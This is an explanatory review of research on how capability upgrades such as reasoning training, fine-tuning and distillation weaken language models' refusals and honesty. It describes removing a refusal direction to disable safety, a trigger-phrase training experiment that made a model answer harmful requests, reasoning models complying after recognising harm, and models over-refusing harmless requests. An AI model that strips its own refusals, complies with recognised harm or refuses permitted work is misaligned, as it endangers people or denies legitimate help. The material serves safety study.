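# Which Capability Upgrades Weaken a Language Model's Refusals and Honesty

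## What does it mean for an upgrade to break safety behavior?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which knows a lot but doesn't consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given answers, and usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. Part of this material is safety training, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. The final instruction-tuned model follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Safety training changes the model less than pretraining does. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relatively small, targeted adjustments to the weights, the billions of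 numbers that make up the model.

Few models stay as they were after safety training. Their developers, or outsiders who download them, later train them to reason at length, connect them to a search engine, give them image input or compress them to run on cheaper hardware. A capability upgrade is any such change that makes a safety-trained model more capable, cheaper to run or more widely usable.

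An upgrade can weaken two safety behaviors, refusal and honesty. Refusal means declining a harmful request. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 chat model from Meta, says it cannot fulfill a request for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. Honesty particularly concerns abstention, which means saying that a question cannot be answered or that the answer is not known. If a user asks when a train that leaves at three o'clock will arrive, but gives neither speed nor distance, an honest model points out that the information is missing instead of calculating an arrival time anyway.

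### Upgrades to the weights and upgrades to the use

Some upgrades change the model's weights, while others change only what goes into the model or what it can do with its output.

| Upgrade | What changes | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Weights | The instruction-tuned model before this training |
| Agent training (practice at multi-step tasks with tools) | Weights | The same model before this training |
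| Adding an encoder for images or speech | A new network, and often the language model's weights too | The text-only model |
| Distillation (training a student model on a teacher model's outputs) | The student's weights | The student before this training, and the teacher |
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | The precision of the weights | The same model at full precision |
| Tools switched on | Only the use | The same weights without tools |
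| Longer inputs | Only the use | The same request in a short prompt |

Reasoning training often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems and rewards the correct ones. A model trained this way writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer.

Knowing whether an upgrade changed the model's weights helps diagnose why its safety behavior broke. If refusals drop when someone switches on a search tool, the weights are the same as before, so the upgrade cannot have erased anything and the cause has to be how the model responds to a new kind of input. After a weight change, either explanation is possible. Comparing two released products seldom isolates one upgrade, because commercial products often combine both kinds and a model may need extra training before it can use tools or long inputs well.

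Changing a model's weights can affect safety even when the new training data contain nothing about safety, though the reason is less obvious in that case. A result in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) made researchers take the problem seriously. The experimenters trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after the training and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, another harmless data set, produced smaller rises in both models.

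### The first few tokens

Safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening words of a model's replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then tested the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without safety training, the model could continue a refusal once its reply began with one.

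To check whether it really does work this way, the same researchers used KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output distribution has moved from another's. They fed harmful answers to the base model and the safety-trained model and computed, at each position $k$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and each $\pi$ gives a model's probabilities for the next token. The value is zero where the two models predict identically. For both Llama and Gemma it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

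Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, suggest this happens because training changes a model most where it predicts badly. After "I'm sorry, but I", the base model already expects the rest of a refusal, so it learns little from the later tokens. They prove a version of this. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a bound on how fast the network's raw scores can change. In their measurements, the probability rose steeply after the opening but leveled off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty the theorem assumes, so the proof describes a tendency in real models.

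If refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply, an upgrade that trains a model to begin every reply by getting straight to work would act directly on those tokens. This account does not fit every model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that, between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply, suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, shows that the trained model's divergence from the starting model stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for shallow safety comes from selected models and settings, and does not establish that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. The depth of safety training varies by model, and it probably affects how much damage an upgrade can do.

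### The refusal direction

The second idea concerns activations, the long lists of numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful instructions, averaged them again over harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

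The difference $r$ is the refusal direction, a direction in a model's internal activations whose strength correlates with refusal. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing this component made the models stop refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. For example, with the component added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga can be dangerous.

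Later work has complicated the picture. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, but strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusals of harmful prompts and over-refusals.

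Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or impossible for them to carry out. Refusing harmful requests and admitting that a question lacks information therefore seem to rely on partly separate mechanisms. An upgrade could damage one and not the other, so it makes sense to test both.

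Training can disturb these directions. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful training examples were enough to weaken the refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and make its geometry drift. Most upgrades, however, do not train on harmful data.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a long-known problem in which training a neural network on a new task overwrites what it learned for an earlier one. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated safety as the earlier task. They gave the base version of Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half harmful prompts with refusals and half harmless prompts that look harmful. Then they trained it on one of three skills. Harmful compliance, averaged over three sets of test prompts, rose to 66.0% after training on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 46.4% after Python programming, and 6.2% after SST2 (labeling film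 reviews as positive or negative).

Mixing in some of the old safety examples during the new training, equal to 5% of the task data, kept the rate below 1% on all three tasks. This fits forgetting well, since repeating old examples should help a model keep a skill it is losing. However, the original safety training was fairly light. It consisted of one round of imitation on 10,000 examples, much less than a large developer applies.

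*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that a fine-tuned model reverts toward its pretrained version because pretraining used so much more data than safety training did. Training two newer models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly raised harmful compliance from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the examples with the largest gradients moved the models closer to their pretrained versions, as measured by KL divergence, and raised harmful compliance further, to 18.4% and 15.1%.

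The examples with the strongest pull were mostly short-answer tasks, where a chat model has to learn to give shorter answers than it usually does. But the film reviews were also a short-answer task, and they did the least damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps a model can learn to give one-word labels for reviews without changing how it responds to anything else, but nobody has tested this across the two setups.

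*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures. After training on just 100 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from complying with 6.2% of harmful prompts to complying with 75.4%. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the rate after 100 examples was 2.4%, slightly lower than at the start, but it reached 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Training without LoRA also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from about 69% to 55%. A developer would notice that drop and probably discard the model.

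Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, ran a similar test on the same model, training it with LoRA on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. They found no loss of safety, with an average harmfulness score of 1.01 before training and 1.00 after, on a five-point scale. Together with Guo and colleagues' results, this suggests that knowing the data is harmless does little to predict whether training will weaken safety. How far the training moves the weights matters a great deal, and an upgrade such as reasoning training may move them a lot or hardly at all.

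"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word for what happens inside the model. Guo and colleagues took a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, trained it on the 100 harmless examples, and measured the signals for refusing and complying at each layer. The signal for refusing still rose through the network, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favor of refusal. Starting the damaged model's replies with a refusal phrase cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1%. So the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse, but had lost the step that turns it into a refusal. This finding connects the three ideas, at least for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the only sizes in the study.

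*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several alternative explanations for the damage, including that safety behavior resides in a sparse set of weights and that the new training data resemble the safety data too closely. These explanations are compatible, and more than one could apply to the same upgrade.

### Measuring a break

Showing that an upgrade broke a safety behavior requires comparing the upgraded model with a matched baseline, ideally its direct parent. Everything else should stay fixed, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 kept the system prompt the same before and after the upgrade for this reason. Comparing a reasoning model with another company's chat model can't separate the effect of the upgrade from the effects of every other difference between the two.

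The main measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test uses plain harmful requests with no attack. Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests with an attack.

Papers also count refusals differently. The simplest method is to search replies for phrases like "I'm sorry" and treat everything else as compliance. Arditi and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure whether a reply is coherent or harmful, so they add a second score from a model trained to detect harmful content. A rambling, useless answer counts as compliance under the first method and as safe under the second. Upgrades that change a model's style can therefore shift the phrase count without making its replies more or less harmful, which also makes rates from different papers hard to compare.

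Two further quantities come from putting the same prompts to the model before and after. The paired shift is the change in a rate, in percentage points. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changes between the two versions, in either direction. Suppose a tester has 100 harmful prompts, and the results look like this:

| | Refused after the upgrade | Complied after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
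| **Refused before** | 83 | 7 |
| **Complied before** | 5 | 5 |

The model complied with 10 of the 100 prompts before the upgrade and 12 after it. It now answers seven prompts that it used to refuse and refuses five that it used to answer. The paired shift is $(7-5)/100$, or 2 points, and churn is $(7+5)/100$, or 12%. A report that gave only the two compliance rates would suggest that little had changed, but the five new refusals don't make up for the seven new answers if those answers concern, say, weapons.

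Some churn is noise, because most models choose their words partly at random. Running the old model twice on the same prompts shows how much noise to expect. Whether a 2-point shift is meaningful with only 100 prompts is a separate question of sample size. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies similar reasoning to training, with a method that limits the rate of safety regressions instead of minimizing an average, as is usual.

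Even a large fall in refusals may be an improvement. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, and an upgraded model may answer them because it understands them better. A tester can distinguish this from a loss of safety only by measuring harmful and harmless prompts separately. Joad and colleagues sort cases into four groups, according to whether the prompt is harmful and whether the model refuses it. If the model's judgment has improved, it refuses fewer harmless prompts but answers no more harmful ones. If it refuses fewer of both, it has just become less likely to refuse in general.

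Over-refusal is also misleading as the only measure. In one test, Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data. The resulting model refused only 1.3% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, but it complied with 76.7% of the harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse can also make it more willing to answer harmful prompts that never appeared in the training, though training on ordinary harmless data changed all three of their models only slightly. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal therefore has to test the model on harmful prompts as well.

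A model that has learned more should say "I don't know" less often. Saying it less often counts against the model's honesty only on questions that have no answer or that the model still gets wrong.

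## Does training a model to reason weaken its refusals?

Developers usually train a model to reason using either SFT on solutions that include a reasoning trace or RLVR on the model's own attempts. The training problems are mostly in mathematics and programming and don't involve harmful requests, so any loss of refusals is a side effect.

Two research groups have compared models before and after this kind of training, and they disagree about RLVR. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, conclude that all the common ways of making a reasoning model damage the original model's safety behavior. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, conclude that SFT damages it but RLVR does not. Much of the disagreement disappears when one compares each model with the model it was actually trained from.

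### Toxic text after three kinds of training

Kini and colleagues tested ten reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models as baselines. Three of the reasoning models were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DeepSeek distilled four others from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The researchers classed the remaining three as trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts at the same problem.

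The most detailed results concern toxicity. The researchers gave each model the openings of about 1,200 offensive passages and asked it to continue each one for about 150 words. Perspective API, an automated scoring service, then rated the toxicity of each continuation. With a neutral system prompt, the average score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 41.9% for the SFT models, 31.4% for the reinforcement learning models and 20.3% for the distilled models. System prompts that explicitly prohibited toxic text reduced the average to 13.5% for the instruction-tuned models, 20.9% for the reinforcement learning models and 13.8% for the distilled models, but only to 40.9% for the SFT models.

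These scores don't measure refusal directly. A model can score low either by declining to continue an insult or by continuing it politely. The study's only direct test of refusal used harmful requests from the HADES data set, and it covered the distilled models and their baselines but not the SFT or reinforcement learning models. The share of requests handled safely fell from 80% to 20%, even though the distilled models had looked nearly unharmed on toxicity.

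The toxicity averages also have a problem. The baseline figure of 17.7% averages all five instruction-tuned models, though each kind of training involved only some of them. The per-model results make it possible to compare each group with its own baselines:

| Training | Baselines for this group | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.0% | 41.9% | +18.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7% | 31.4% | +21.7 |
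| Distillation | 20.0% | 20.3% | +0.3 |

This reverses the order of the two worst groups, so reinforcement learning now seems to do more damage than SFT. That contradicts Kini and colleagues' own summary and Cho and colleagues' results. The small change for distillation is an average of large changes in both directions. The 7B model scored 16.9 points below its baseline, while the 8B Llama model scored 11.5 points above its baseline.

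### The wrong parents

All of these comparisons assume that the reasoning model was developed from the baseline, but this is false for the reinforcement learning group.

Kini and colleagues compare one member of the group, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. However, Luo, Tan and colleagues developed DeepScaleR from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which is also in the study as one of the distilled models. The distilled model scored 23.3% on toxicity and DeepScaleR scored 23.6%, so the reinforcement learning added 0.3 points, and the other 11.4 points of the reported rise were there before it began.

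The same error affects an extra check in the study. A second model, DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, was trained on programming problems and scored 23.9%. Kini and colleagues took this as evidence that GRPO-style training raises toxicity whatever the subject matter. But Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* model card lists the same distilled parent, and that shared parent is a simpler explanation for the two models' similar scores.

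The group's other two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, have 4 billion parameters and are treated as descendants of a baseline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. But Qwen, the team behind the models, describes that baseline as an update of Qwen3-4B's non-thinking mode, so the comparison with Qwen3-4B runs backward, from a later release to an earlier one. Qwen3-4B also isn't a clean example of reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team made its smaller models by distillation from larger ones, first training them on the larger models' outputs and then matching their token probabilities. Qwen lists the training stage of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 only as "Pretraining & Post-training", which doesn't establish that it descends from the Instruct model.

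Kini and colleagues' figures for reinforcement learning therefore can't show how it affects a safety-trained model. Only one of these models can be compared with the actual model it was trained from, and that one barely changed.

The distilled models raise a similar doubt. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page lists the 1.5B version's starting model as Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, which is specialized in mathematics, rather than the instruction-tuned baseline. The distilled model may therefore have had less safety training than the baseline. If its starting model never learned to refuse as reliably, part of the fall from 80% to 20% reflects that difference rather than a loss of refusals.

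The SFT results are more reliable. All three models belong to the s1.1 series, and Cho and colleagues confirm that the series' 32B model started from Qwen's instruction-tuned model of that size. Toxicity rose in all three, by 28.4, 8.6 and 16.9 points. The SFT models also did worse on a privacy test. The researchers put personal details such as email addresses in the prompt, added three examples of refusing to reveal them, and then asked for one of the details. The instruction-tuned models revealed it 22.4% of the time and the SFT models 82.7%.

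One SFT finding probably overstates how often the models refuse. When asked to judge short everyday scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong", the SFT models apparently refused 82.7% of the time, up from 0.5%. But the smallest of them refused every scenario when the prompt included no examples and none when it included five. It more likely failed to give its verdict in the required format until it saw examples than became more cautious.

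### How far the models moved

Kini and colleagues suggest that safety suffers because reasoning training shifts a model's whole distribution of outputs. To test this, they used KL divergence to measure how far three 1.5B reasoning models are from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For comparison, they also measured how far instruction tuning had moved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from its base version. The figures below are for neutral prompts.

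| Change | News questions | Moral judgments | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruction-tuned | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Instruction-tuned to SFT | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |
| Instruction-tuned to DeepScaleR | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| Instruction-tuned to distilled | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |

Of the three models, the SFT model moved furthest on every kind of prompt and had the largest rise in toxicity. This fits the hypothesis, but three models are very few, and one of them is derived from another. Kini and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal.

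The size of the numbers is also hard to interpret, because the divergence adds up over every token of a reply. If a model writes a reasoning trace $z$ and then an answer $y$, the total splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

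The first part measures the change in the trace, and the second measures the change in the answer given that trace. A difference of only 0.5 per token adds up to 350 over 700 tokens. A model could therefore reach a very high total just by writing a long trace where its parent would have written none, even if it still refused exactly as before.

### Reinforcement learning from safety-trained models

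Cho and colleagues collected or trained six RLVR models and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They did the same with two SFT models, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B. Every model received the same 1,418 harmful prompts from five data sets, with no system prompt and the phrase "Let's think step by step" at the start of the reply. One automated judge decided whether each reply was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

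The harmful compliance rate rose by an average of 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but fell by 3.2 points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The average harmfulness score rose by 0.83 after SFT and barely changed after RLVR. Huang and colleagues (2025) measured a larger increase after reasoning training, from 16.7% to 60.4%.

The RLVR average mixes two kinds of starting model, though. Three of the six models started from instruction-tuned versions that had learned to refuse. The others started from base models. The table gives harmful compliance on the largest data set, I-BeaverTails, which has 1,000 prompts, followed by the change over all five sets, weighted by their size. (Averaging these changes reproduces the published figures of 24.8 and 3.2 points.)

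| Starting model | Training | I-BeaverTails | Change on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-trained** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 14.3% to 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% to 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% to 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% to 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% to 50.3% | +34.3 |
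| **Base** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% to 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with GRPO | 62.6% to 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++ | 62.6% to 38.0% | −20.4 |

The average fall in compliance comes entirely from the two models in the bottom rows. Their shared parent already complied with about 60% of harmful prompts, so it was not very safe before the reasoning training. The three models with safety-trained parents all became more compliant, by 2.3 points on average.

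Most of these rises are small enough to be noise. The 32B model's 5.8-point rise on I-BeaverTails probably isn't, because the standard errors before and after are only about one point each. On the four smaller data sets, the same model got slightly better on two, slightly worse on one and stayed the same on the other. Cho and colleagues tested for a rise in the average over all six models, so their test couldn't detect a rise in some models if falls in others outweighed it.

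Even so, the difference between RLVR and SFT is real. The cleanest comparison in either study is between three models in the table that have the same 32B parent, took the same test, and differ mainly in how they learned to reason. RLVR raised harmful compliance by 4 points, while SFT raised it by 15 points with one data set and 34 with the other.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the RLVR model also learned much less. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, it went from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem solved. OpenThinker reached 60.0% and s1.1 reached 53.3%. Training that hardly changes what a model can do might also leave its refusals mostly intact. The base models provide some evidence against this explanation. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2% on another mathematics test, while its harmful compliance rose only 2.6 points. But that model hadn't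 had the safety training that an upgrade might undo. The evidence doesn't include a safety-trained model that gained as much from RLVR as OpenThinker and s1.1 gained from SFT.

Among the models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), greater capability didn't mean a greater loss of safety. OpenThinker solved more competition problems than s1.1, but its safety fell less than half as much. The data or the training must explain the difference, but Cho and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

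### What the theorem can guarantee

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why RLVR should preserve safety. They model a reply in two steps. First the model picks a path $r$, roughly a way of going about the answer, and then it writes the tokens. Each path has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. RLVR maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, which is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that does this best gives each path the probability

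$$p^{\star}(r\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'}p_{\text{ref}}(r'\mid x)\,e^{g(r')/\beta}},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability. In other words, training multiplies the weight of each path by $e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With $w=e^{g/\beta}$, the expected safety changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

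If reward and safety are statistically independent across the paths, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change at all.

Suppose a model takes an unsafe path 10% of the time, and that path earns a reward of 1 while the safe paths earn 0. At $\beta=1$, the unsafe path's weight becomes $0.1\times e\approx 0.27$, against 0.9 for the safe paths, so its share rises to 23%. At $\beta=0.5$ its share rises to 45%. If every path earns the same reward, all the weights grow by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling, so the unsafe path stays at 10% whatever $\beta$ is. A program that checks mathematics gives a reward of 0 to every answer to a request for help with fraud, so on this account RLVR should not change those answers.

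Cho and colleagues prove that even when independence fails, the change in safety can't exceed the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the distance between the new model and the old one. The table below compares this bound with the true change in the example where only the unsafe path earns a reward. The last row uses the $\beta$ that the paper's appendix gives for the 7B models.

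| $\beta$ | Unsafe share after training | True change in safety | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.35 | 1.17 |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 3.00 |

A probability can't change by more than 1, so a bound of 3 is uninformative. The appendix gives $\beta=0.001$ for the 32B model, where the bound is uninformative too. At such values, the KL penalty is far too weak to keep the ideal policy near the starting model, so the argument depends entirely on independence, which would have to hold almost perfectly. At $\beta=0.0001$, an advantage of 0.001 in the chance of a reward multiplies a path's odds by about 22,000, which would take the unsafe path from 10% to more than 99.9%. Real training never gets near this ideal policy, and Cho and colleagues also stopped theirs early, which probably protected their models more than the penalty did.

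A deeper limitation is that the theorem finds the best policy for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on mathematics can change how it answers a request for a weapon, which is the kind of side effect that needs explaining. The theorem's logic would also apply to SFT, where the mathematical training data contains no harmful requests either, yet SFT raised harmful compliance by 24.8 points. The theorem therefore can't explain why the two methods differ.

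A more likely reason is that RLVR trains a model on text it wrote. Lyu and colleagues proved, by analyzing gradients in safety training, that a model learns little from tokens it already expects. A model's own attempts consist mostly of such tokens. In SFT, the model has to imitate someone else's solutions, which include many words it would rarely have chosen, so its weights have to change more. Neither group tested this explanation, but it is consistent with the SFT model's very large KL divergence.

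Cho and colleagues' other case, in which reward and safety are correlated, occurs when someone designs the reward that way. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the experimenters rewarded gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests came with a certain opening phrase. Before this training, the model had given no harmful answers on a standard test. By the end, it answered 96% of the requests with the phrase and under 1% of those without it. Midway through training, however, it also answered up to a third of the requests without the phrase. The theorem doesn't account for this kind of spillover from one prompt to another.

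### Reasoning about safety

The training discussed so far ignored safety, but some developers use a model's reasoning to improve its refusals. The idea is that a model that can work through a mathematics problem can also work out whether a request is harmful, instead of responding automatically in the first few words of its reply.

Guan and colleagues proposed an influential early version, deliberative alignment, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) explain in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The developer shows a strong reasoning model a prompt together with the written safety policy for that kind of request. The model writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy, then an answer. A second model filters out poor examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a model to produce the same traces and answers, so that it learns to recall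 and apply the policy without seeing it. A round of reinforcement learning often follows. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes a similar two-stage recipe as the common practice, in which second-stage rewards depend on whether the final answer is safe.

The largest developers report that refusals have improved along with reasoning. OpenAI tested its models with cyberattack jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests of any recent model. On coding requests related to cyberattacks,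 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

These results show that a more capable reasoning model can also refuse better than its predecessor. Reasoning may not be the cause, because each release changes many things at once, including the safety training. OpenAI says in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Better refusals also don't guarantee better honesty. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts telling it to assert low-harm falsehoods.

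Smaller studies better isolate the effect of the training method. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), reinforcement learning with safety in the reward made a model safer than its starting point in nearly every category of AttaQ, a set of harmful questions. It also did better than using SFT to train the model on examples of safe reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) compares the two methods using the same prompts and starting model. The SFT version behaved safely, but it refused too many harmless requests and resisted jailbreaks less well than the reinforcement learning version. Reinforcement learning compares well with SFT in these studies too, although they tested how well each method teaches safety rather than how well it preserves existing safety.

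Pathmanathan and Huang found that deliberative alignment taught small models to reason about safety, but not reliably. They applied it to six instruction-tuned models, using traces from seven reasoning models, and sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt. For many of the prompts on which a model had failed, more than half of the replies were safe. The models were still unreliable after reinforcement learning.

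The unsafe replies also had a lower average KL divergence per token from the model before training than the safe replies did, which suggests that they reflected the model's old behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang used a related measure to choose among the eight replies, picking the one for which the model's internal activations least resembled those of the starting model. This lowered the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks.

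This complicates Kini and colleagues' idea that drift is a warning sign. Large drift from the instruction-tuned model may remove its refusals when the training ignores safety, but after training that teaches safety, the dangerous replies are the ones that drifted too little. A developer who measures only the amount of drift can't tell these situations apart.

Safety training can also make a model's final answers safer without making its reasoning safer. In *SAVeR²*, standard reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO produced high safety rates for final answers but consistently failed to make the reasoning traces safe. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe content better in their answers than in their traces. Kini and colleagues scored only the final outputs, so their results can't be used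 to tell whether a model that refused had first worked out how to comply.

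## How does a reasoning model come to comply with a request it recognizes as harmful?

Even when a reasoning model complies with a harmful request, its trace often shows that it recognized the harm. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject test set. The models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked to classify them, but complied with 60% to 95% when given them as ordinary prompts. The non-reasoning baselines complied with fewer than 5%. The reasoning models' compliance rates are high partly because the threshold for compliance was low. GPT-5 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as compliance, so a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail counted.

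Something therefore goes wrong after the model recognizes the harm and before it writes the answer. Researchers have looked for the cause in the last tokens of the reasoning trace, in the arguments the trace contains, and in the neurons that reasoning training changes.

### The late drop in refusal

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. For the activations $h_j$ at token $j$, it computes

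$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h_j)=\sigma(w^{\top}h_j+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from examples and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The examples were harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered. The probe classified over 95% of unseen examples correctly.

The researchers then applied the probe to every token from the start of the request to the end of the trace. In models that did badly on safety tests, such as DeepSeek's distilled 7B and 8B models, the refusal score rose and leveled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that closes the trace just before the answer. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

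The marker is the same for every request, but the drop occurs only for harmful ones, so the drop must depend on earlier text. Information moves between tokens through attention heads, small components in each layer of the network. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a few heads that pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off the top 3% brought harmful compliance below 10%. Before that, it was just under a third for the two distilled models on one of the test sets.

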